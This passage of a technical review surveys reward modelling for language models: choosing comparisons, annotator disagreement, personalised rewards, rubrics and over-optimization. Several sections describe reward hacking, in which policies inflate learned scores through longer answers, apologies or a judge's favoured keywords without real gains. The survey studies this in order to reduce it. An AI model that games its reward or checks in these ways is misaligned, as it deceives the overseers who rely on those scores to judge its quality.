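This formula grows very slowly. Repeating the gain made between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would require a total of about 1.2 billion. A plain logarithm fitted the smallest model's results almost as well and would require 150 million. Both figures extrapolate far beyond the data. Because the experiment used 300 comparisons per prompt, the number of prompts also grew, from two to 1,000, and some of the gain may come from that variety.

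### Which answers to compare

When annotators' time is limited, developers can choose comparisons carefully. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated 100 items with fixed true values and tried to recover those values from noisy comparisons. Their best method favours close contests by scoring each comparison as p(1 − p), where p is the estimated chance that the first item wins. An even match scores 0.25 and a 90:10 match scores 0.09. The method needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while a Bradley-Terry model with random pairs needed more than 17,500 to do better.

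Reward models for text seem to need the opposite. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models answer each prompt in a large collection. They tried several rules for choosing which two answers a language model should judge, then trained a reward model on each resulting dataset.

| Rule for choosing the pair | Benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 62.9 |
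| Greatest uncertainty about the outcome | 58.7 |
| Random | 56.8 |
| Two answers that both look strong | 51.4 |
| Always the same large model against the same small one | 39.0 |
| No preference training | 29.0 |

Choosing uncertain pairs was not measurably better than choosing at random, since differences below 2 points could be noise. In the simulation, the same 100 items came up repeatedly, so mistakes on close calls averaged out. In reward modelling, most answers appear only once, so a pair with a clear difference probably teaches the model more than a close one. Variety also matters, because the last rule produces large gaps too and still did worst.

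The savings for reward models were moderate: they needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match reward models trained on the original dataset of roughly 60,000. Melikidze and colleagues also trained language models directly on the pairs, without a reward model. These needed only 5,000 to 10,000 selected pairs to beat the same models trained on 60,000 random ones.

Another option is to draw on more answers for each comparison. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) found that a reward model trained on 2,048 comparisons that each included the best of 16 answers did as well as one trained on 8,192 that each included the better of two. However, the labels came from another reward model, and a person would take much longer to find the best of 16 answers than the better of two.

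### How often people agree

Suppose 75% of people prefer one answer to the other in every pair in a test. A perfect model always picks the answer most people prefer, but it matches a randomly chosen person's label only 75% of the time. If the test uses the majority of several people's labels instead, the same model scores higher, because a majority label is more likely than a single label to match what most people prefer.

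| Labels per pair | Perfect model's accuracy | Labels that match their own pair's majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 100% |
| 3 | 84% | 81% |
| 5 | 90% | 78% |
| 15 | 98% | 75% |

The last column, a natural estimate of the noise ceiling for single labels, is far too high when each problem has few labels, and is always 100% when each has only one. Choices13k largely avoids this bias because it has about 16 people per problem. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) deals with a similar bias in people's labels of emotions.

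Many preference datasets have few labels per comparison. One of the four datasets in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) had a single labeller for most of its comparisons. In PRISM, no two people judge the same item. With a fixed number of labels, collecting fewer per pair covers more pairs but makes test scores ambiguous. A model that matches 70% of single labels could be close to the highest achievable score if that is 75%, or far below it if that is 95%.

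A second label for each pair helps estimate the highest accuracy a model could reach, but does not determine it. A perfect model would match 75% of single labels if people split 75:25 on every pair, and also if they were unanimous on half the pairs and evenly split on the rest. Two people would agree 62.5% of the time in the first case and 75% in the second.

People who judge the same pair of answers often disagree about which is better. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found real disagreement in 39% of pairs in one dataset, MultiPref, and 24% in another, HelpSteer2. In a sample of disagreements from each, more than 75% involved taste or an unclear prompt, and the most common cause was the length of the answers. Errors in the answers contributed to 14% of the disagreements sampled from MultiPref and 24% of those from HelpSteer2. Reward models trained on these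 data still scored one answer clearly higher on divisive pairs, much as they did when annotators agreed.

The ceiling also depends on who does the labelling. In MultiPref, two experts and two crowdworkers judged each pair. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reports that the two experts disagreed 50.1% of the time, on a scale that allowed ties. Even when the two members of each group agreed, the groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of pairs.

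Some disagreement is avoidable. In *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), which covers questions about images, clearer instructions raised the rate at which annotators did not contradict each other from 63% to 75%. Researchers also remove some disagreement by filtering the data. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), three to five people judged each pair, and the researchers kept the three judgments that agreed most and dropped pairs on which even those differed widely. They report agreement of 0.89 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while Zhang and colleagues measured 0.27 and 0.39 without such filtering. If annotators could only answer A or B, any five votes would include three that match, so this procedure would produce perfect agreement even if they answered at random. HelpSteer3 used a finer scale, which weakens this effect but does not remove it.

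Raters sometimes agree little about which option is better. In *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026), 15 listeners compared each pair of synthetic voices. When the listeners were randomly split into two halves, the majority in each half picked the same winner only 53% of the time on the cleanest recordings.

In the *WorldPM* experiments, accuracy at predicting chatbot users' votes stayed below 70%. Noise in the votes probably isn't the only reason, because the best Skywork model later matched 79.8% of the votes in the same test. Unless its training data included some of the test pairs, the highest accuracy possible despite the noise must be about 80% or more. However, the *WorldPM* scores also adjust for style, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

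### One person's preferences

Large datasets do not help much with a person whose tastes differ from the average. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. A single reward model for everyone can satisfy at most 51% of them, while a model that takes the user's identity into account could satisfy them all.

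Their reward model has a shared part and a personal part:

r(x, y) for person h = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + … + w_Kφ_K(x, y)

A neural network learns the features φ₁ to φ_K from all the annotators' comparisons. These features are the same for everybody, and only the weights w are specific to person h. For a new person, the features stay fixed and logistic regression estimates the weights from that person's first few comparisons. The model is therefore a hybrid that learns from data what people can care about and uses a simple formula to combine those things for each person.

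*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) describes a similar method, LoRe, in which each shared feature is a weighted sum of the language model's features. With 4,096 model features and ten shared features, the population shares 40,960 weights and each person adds ten. Fifty comparisons, the number that *One Adapts to Any* (2026) allows each new user in one of its tests, are too few to determine 4,096 weights but may give a fair estimate of ten. More comparisons from one person won't fix the error, though, if that person cares about a quality that none of the shared features captures.

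Barreto and colleagues also work out how to divide a labelling budget. For m people who each label n pairs, the gap between a model's error in training and its error on the whole population depends mainly on

(W/n + B) / m

where W is how much the error varies from pair to pair for one person, and B is how much the average error varies between people. Suppose W is 4, B is 1 and the budget is 10,000 labels. With 100 people labelling 100 pairs each, the expression is 0.0104. With 10,000 people labelling one pair each, it is 0.0005, about 21 times smaller. More labels from the same 100 people would never bring it below 0.01. But a single label per person cannot show which tastes go together, so learning good shared features presumably requires at least a few from each.

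In their experiments, the personal model's advantage over an ordinary reward model grew with the number of annotators and with how much they disagreed. Other tests of personalisation use simulated users. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) simulated five users, each a weighted mixture of ten existing reward models, and gave each method 50 examples to adapt to each user. Two flexible methods got worse after adapting, while a simpler one with fixed weights held up better. The paper's own method, which uses only a few of its component models at a time, did best. Real people would be a harder test, because users simulated this way suit methods that assume weighted sums.

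### Scores for named criteria

In expert fields, labels are expensive and experts do not always agree. For *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), three annotators with PhDs ranked research reports written by AI systems. They agreed 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussion, though some of that increase may reflect persuasion rather than corrected mistakes.

*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) starts from the hypothesis that a reward model learns more effectively if people say which option they prefer on each feature as well as overall. The paper acknowledges that someone may prefer a football to a basketball without having any view about bounciness, colour or size in general.

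*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) applies named criteria to law. Language models judge each answer on points such as whether it is faithful to its sources, and a fixed hierarchy turns these judgments into 1,220 preference pairs. When other language models redid the judgments, 91.7% of the pairs kept the same preferred answer and only 1.2% reversed. This agreement does not show that lawyers would agree with the models, but a lawyer can check each judgment separately.

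Choosing the criteria and how to combine them reintroduces the bias of a hand-written model. A weighted sum can fail on special cases, as it did in Moral Machine dilemmas that pitted a human against an animal. A legal answer that invents a precedent may be another such case, since no amount of clarity should make up for it. A hierarchy can express that rule, unlike a plain weighted sum, but only if someone thinks to include it.

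## How reward models score responses unlike their training data

More comparisons and better labels make a reward model more accurate on answers like the ones people compared. But when developers train a language model to get high scores, its answers change, and the reward model has to score kinds of answers that nobody has compared. After enough training, the scores can keep rising while the answers get worse. Limiting the training, collecting fresh comparisons and having the reward model reason before it scores can reduce this problem, but none has eliminated it. Written scoring criteria add the kind of structure cognitive models have, but the language model can still learn to raise its scores in ways the criteria don't cover.

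### How training moves the answers

Suppose annotators compared answers of 50 to 300 words and usually preferred the longer one because it contained more useful detail. The reward model may learn that longer answers are better. Training the language model, or *policy*, against these scores then makes 400-word answers more common, and later 800-word answers, even though the extra words may be padding. This is an input shift, because people's reactions to any given answer haven't changed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use answer length as their example and say that policies in their other experiments wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. Reward models can favor other features too. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that had learned to give high scores to apologies.

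The problem resembles the one in the transfer study of lotteries, where flexible learners lost the most accuracy when the lotteries changed. This is only an analogy, because the study did not test reward models. Reward models start with a language model's knowledge, and there is no structured model to compare them with.

The way new inputs are chosen also makes the test harder for reward models than it was for the lottery models. Experimenters chose the new lotteries without knowing where the models would go wrong. Training against a reward model searches for high-scoring answers, which include both good answers and ones the reward model overrates. A reward model could be fairly accurate on the average new answer and still mislead, because the search favours its overestimates.

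### When the score rises and quality falls

*Over-optimization* is training that keeps raising the learned score while true quality falls. To measure it cheaply, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model, held out a tenth, and used the rest to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against each small model, either by picking the answer it scored highest out of n or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the large model.

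They measured how far the policy had moved by its *KL divergence* from the original policy, which is zero if the two give every answer the same probability and grows as they differ. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gain in true score followed

best of n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast quality improves at first and β how soon it turns down. For the best of n answers, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the first formula gives these gains:

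| Answers to choose from | d | Gain in true score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Picking from 60,000 answers is then hardly better than picking from four. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it still fit the results when they tested it on up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers moving outside the range of the training data, where the link between score and quality weakens. Random error in the scores cannot explain it. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and independent noise, both normally distributed and equally variable. An answer that scores 3 points above average is then, on average, 1.5 points better than average. Noise accounts for the other half of the apparent gain, but a higher score still means a better answer on average.

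Larger reward models had a smaller β, and training on more comparisons also raised the peak. There was weak evidence that reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons were equally robust, regardless of their size or amount of training data. Perhaps surprisingly, a larger policy did not over-optimize more than a smaller one.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later reported the same rise and fall for methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. Correcting for length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

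Aouad and colleagues asked how far developers can push a policy with a given amount of data. In their theory, if M is the number of comparisons and K the divergence,

gain ≤ σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the spread in the answers' true quality and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further cannot raise the limit and risks over-optimization. The divergence for the best of n answers is roughly log n − 1, so the number of answers to choose from should grow about in proportion to the number of comparisons. Their experiments tested how the best achievable gain grows with M, and the rule for K rests mainly on the theory.

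A policy's true score can fall a lot during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a policy on medical questions, scoring its answers against a written list of criteria, and evaluated it on a different, harder medical test. Its true score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while its training score rose to 72%. In a similar experiment on science questions, the true score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

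A rising true score can also hide a problem. *CriticHack* (2026) trained robot policies against visual reward models and describes cases in which the robots succeeded at the task more often while one specific kind of failure also became more common. In most of these language model experiments, the "true" score came from another model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out a further source of error, the gap between what annotators pick and what they actually want.

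### New prompts and new subjects

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) was designed to test reward models on prompts they were unlikely to have seen. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one good answer above three bad ones, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Models that led the original RewardBench scored 20 or more points lower on RewardBench 2.

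*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compares about two dozen reward models across five benchmarks, including RewardBench 2. The best model, a Skywork model with 8 billion parameters, averaged 84.1%. It was right on 96.7% of the safety questions but only 66.3% of those with a precise instruction, such as answering without the letter u. Another model from the same Skywork series averaged 76.9%, and all the others averaged between 60% and 69%.

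Style has been a particular weakness. RM-Bench, from 2024, pairs right and wrong answers in different styles, and in its hard pairs the wrong answer has the more impressive formatting and detail. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces these scores, for which guessing would give 50%:

| Reward model | Easy pairs | Normal pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Skywork model, 27 billion parameters | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
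| Skywork V2, 0.6 billion | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork V2, 8 billion | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| Skywork V2, 8 billion, 40M version | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

The earlier model did worse than guessing on the hard pairs, and the newest one gets almost all of them right. It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from better extrapolation. A reward model trained on tens of millions of pairs may have seen many similar cases, and if so, the test inputs no longer differ much from its training data. Training data can also overlap directly with a test's prompts. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) notes that Skywork's developers removed 4,957 pairs from an earlier dataset of about 80,000 because those pairs overlapped with RewardBench's prompts.

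Results are weaker when tests deliberately use subjects outside the training data. *RM-OPD* (2026) took a reward model that writes out its reasoning, trained it on three specialist subjects, and tested it on others. Its accuracy on ordinary chat rose from 59.4% before the training to 61.0% after. On pairs of creative texts, it did worse than a model trained in a simpler way (65.0% against 67.7%). In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers adjusted a language model judge until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time on 15 code directories. On the full set of 54 repositories, the same judge agreed 51.9% of the time.

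### The same answer in other words

A small difference in how a reward model computes its score can change which new inputs it handles well. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two kinds of reward model. The usual, *explicit* kind computes a score from the network's features for the whole answer. The *implicit* kind inside DPO scores an answer by how much more probable training has made it. The researchers trained both kinds from the same six language models, on the same comparisons of chat answers and with the same Bradley-Terry loss.

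| Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| New answers of the same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Those answers paraphrased, or translated into French or Spanish | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

Explicit models were better at recognising a good answer when it was reworded, though they also lost almost nine points. The difference was larger in a simpler experiment, in which both kinds of model learned to prefer four phrases expressing agreement to four expressing disagreement. Explicit models then ranked paraphrases of these phrases perfectly, while implicit models were right only about 2% of the time.

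Guessing alone would not make a model wrong 98% of the time. Training an implicit reward model makes the preferred words more probable, which makes other words that could have replaced them less probable, including synonyms. An explicit reward model uses features in which paraphrases are already close together. The implicit model's error is the reverse of the problem with reworded moral scenarios, where language models missed changes in meaning when the wording was similar.

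Razin and colleagues tested implicit models on a puzzle about finding a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. The models told valid routes from invalid ones 99% of the time without ever producing a valid route themselves. This refutes some researchers' earlier suggestion that implicit models do worse because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them.

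Neither kind is more robust in general. When the researchers trained on mathematics instead, both kinds were right only 51% to 52% of the time on chat and code (last row of the table), so a method that handles new wording well may not help when the subject changes.

### Whether benchmark scores predict training results

Developers care about a reward model's benchmark score mostly as a guide to how good a system the model will produce. The score is a good guide when the model is used to pick the best of several answers. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers on tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. The correlation between the models' RewardBench 2 scores and the quality of the answers they chose was 0.87. *RM-Bench* (2024) found a similar relationship for mathematics and code.

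Results differed for reinforcement learning, where Malik and colleagues trained the same policy with 17 reward models. Very poor reward models gave poor results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced about equally good policies. Some high-scoring reward models did badly because they came from a different family of language models than the policy, or had learned from different prompts than those used to train it. The researchers also reported the best checkpoint of each run, so their results would not show a later decline. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had earlier found that among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after training.

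The contrast makes sense if input shift is the cause. Choosing among 16 answers gives a divergence of only about 1.8, and the original policy could have written every candidate. Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further. No fixed set of test answers can include the ones a policy will learn to produce during training, so *From Approximation to Emergence* defines a reward model's generalization gap as the difference between its accuracy on its training data and its accuracy on the optimized policy's answers.

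### Penalties, ensembles and fresh comparisons

The standard precaution is to penalize the policy for drifting from the original, and Liu and colleagues write this penalty as a multiple of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping training early. It kept the policy closer to the original, but at any given distance the answers were no better than without it. They warn that this may depend on the settings. The penalty limits how far the reward model's inputs shift from its training data, but it does not correct the reward model's errors.

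Another approach is to lower scores that are uncertain. Developers can train several reward models, called an *ensemble*, and reduce an answer's score when the models score it differently. A 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, cited by Aouad and colleagues, found that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward models but do not eliminate it. The lottery example may show why. A random forest is also an ensemble, but its trees' predictions differ no more for a very large prize than for the largest prize in the training data. Similarly, several reward models trained on the same comparisons may all have learned that longer is better, in which case they would all give a very long answer a high score.

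Wang and colleagues get a measure of uncertainty from a single model, by having it generate a range of possible scores for each answer. They then rank answers by

mean score − 0.4 × standard deviation

This raised average accuracy only slightly, from 57.6% to 57.8%, in choosing the best of 32 answers. The uncertainty was more useful for deciding when not to trust the model. Accuracy on helpfulness comparisons rose from 80.8% to 88.1% when the least certain 30% were set aside. Developers could have people judge those instead.

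Collecting fresh comparisons addresses the shift most directly, because it turns the policy's new answers into training data. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting training into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds βd log k to the final true score. Going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, and gaining that much again takes four rounds in total. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes diminishing gains from repeated retraining. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model* tries to use fewer new labels by feeding the policy's changing internal states to the reward model, so that its scores adapt during training.

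None of these remedies contains a theory of what people value. Fresh comparisons work for the same reason that training on more varied lotteries helped the random forest.

### Reasoning before scoring

A reward model that writes a critique before scoring can use general knowledge that still applies to an unfamiliar answer, such as the rules of arithmetic, which hold whatever the answer's style. Unlike a cognitive model, the critique does not fix the form of the score in advance.

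Some evidence suggests that reasoning before scoring helps more as inputs become less familiar. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) studied models that predict, partway through a solution, how well it will turn out. On problems like those in training, a model that reasoned first had a slightly lower squared error than one that directly output a number. On harder competition problems, its error was less than half the other model's.

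Reasoning also delays over-optimization but does not prevent it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), judges with 1.7 billion parameters scored a policy during training, and a much larger model evaluated it. When the judges did not reason, the larger model's scores eventually collapsed even as the training scores kept rising. Reasoning judges led to a higher peak and a milder decline in the larger model's scores. Correct verdicts often come with bad reasons, so a policy may be able to exploit those reasons too.

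### Written criteria and what they leave out

Written criteria, or *rubrics*, resemble a cognitive model more than the other remedies tried so far, because people choose which features of an answer matter. If the criteria are right, they should work as well on unfamiliar answers as on familiar ones.

Rubrics need not come entirely from a theorist. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, used 12,000 human critiques to train a model that lists the key points a good critique should make about a pair of answers. They rewarded a reasoning reward model for picking the right answer, and for covering these points, by the formula

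2m / (2m + u + 2e)

where m is the number of points the critique gets right, u the number it misses and e the number it gets wrong. A critique with three right, one missing and one wrong scores 0.67. Using these rubrics on another 48,000 comparisons that had no human critiques, they improved on rival training methods across seven benchmarks. This is a hybrid, since people's critiques supply the criteria and a learned model extends them to new cases.

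The formula also counts only the listed points, so a false claim about anything else doesn't lower the score. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang and colleagues found a similar problem when they considered rewarding critiques only for covering the points that people had made. Models tended to exploit that measure, so the researchers chose one that also depends on how many of a critique's own points match people's.

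Omissions from a rubric matter more in training than in an ordinary test. Suppose a rubric gives one point for every relevant fact, and people would also take off two points for every invented one. An answer with five true facts scores 5 either way, but an answer with eight true facts and four invented ones gets 8 from the rubric and 0 from people. If such answers are rare, the rubric will predict people's preferences quite well, but training against it makes them common. Gao and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that, under certain conditions, optimizing a score that omits some of what people value can cause unlimited harm, regardless of the optimization method.

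*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports on a judge that gave a lot of weight to certain keywords when it checked an AI system's explanations. An automatic optimizer rewrote the system's instructions so that every explanation began with a fixed passage full of those words, and the pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0% with no improvement in substance.

A score can include the right features and still have the wrong form. Suppose a hand-written rule makes an answer's value proportional to the square root of its length, and this fits well up to 300 words. The rule implies that an answer of 1,200 words is worth twice as much as one of 300. A decision tree trained on the same comparisons would give both the same score. If people lose patience after 400 words, both models are wrong, but the tree gives the policy no reason to go beyond 300 words, while the rule rewards every extra one. Continuing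 a trend beyond the data helped structured models predict new lotteries. During training, the same property can push a policy steadily in the wrong direction. (An ordinary reward model can do this too, since its score is a weighted sum of features and may keep rising with them.)

To make a structured score harder to exploit, developers have to change the score or how they use it during training. *Rubric Dropout* proposes randomly leaving out some criteria as training proceeds, which makes it harder for a policy to tailor its answers to the whole list. But leaving out criteria can't fill gaps in the list, so if no criterion covers invented facts, the score still won't penalize them.
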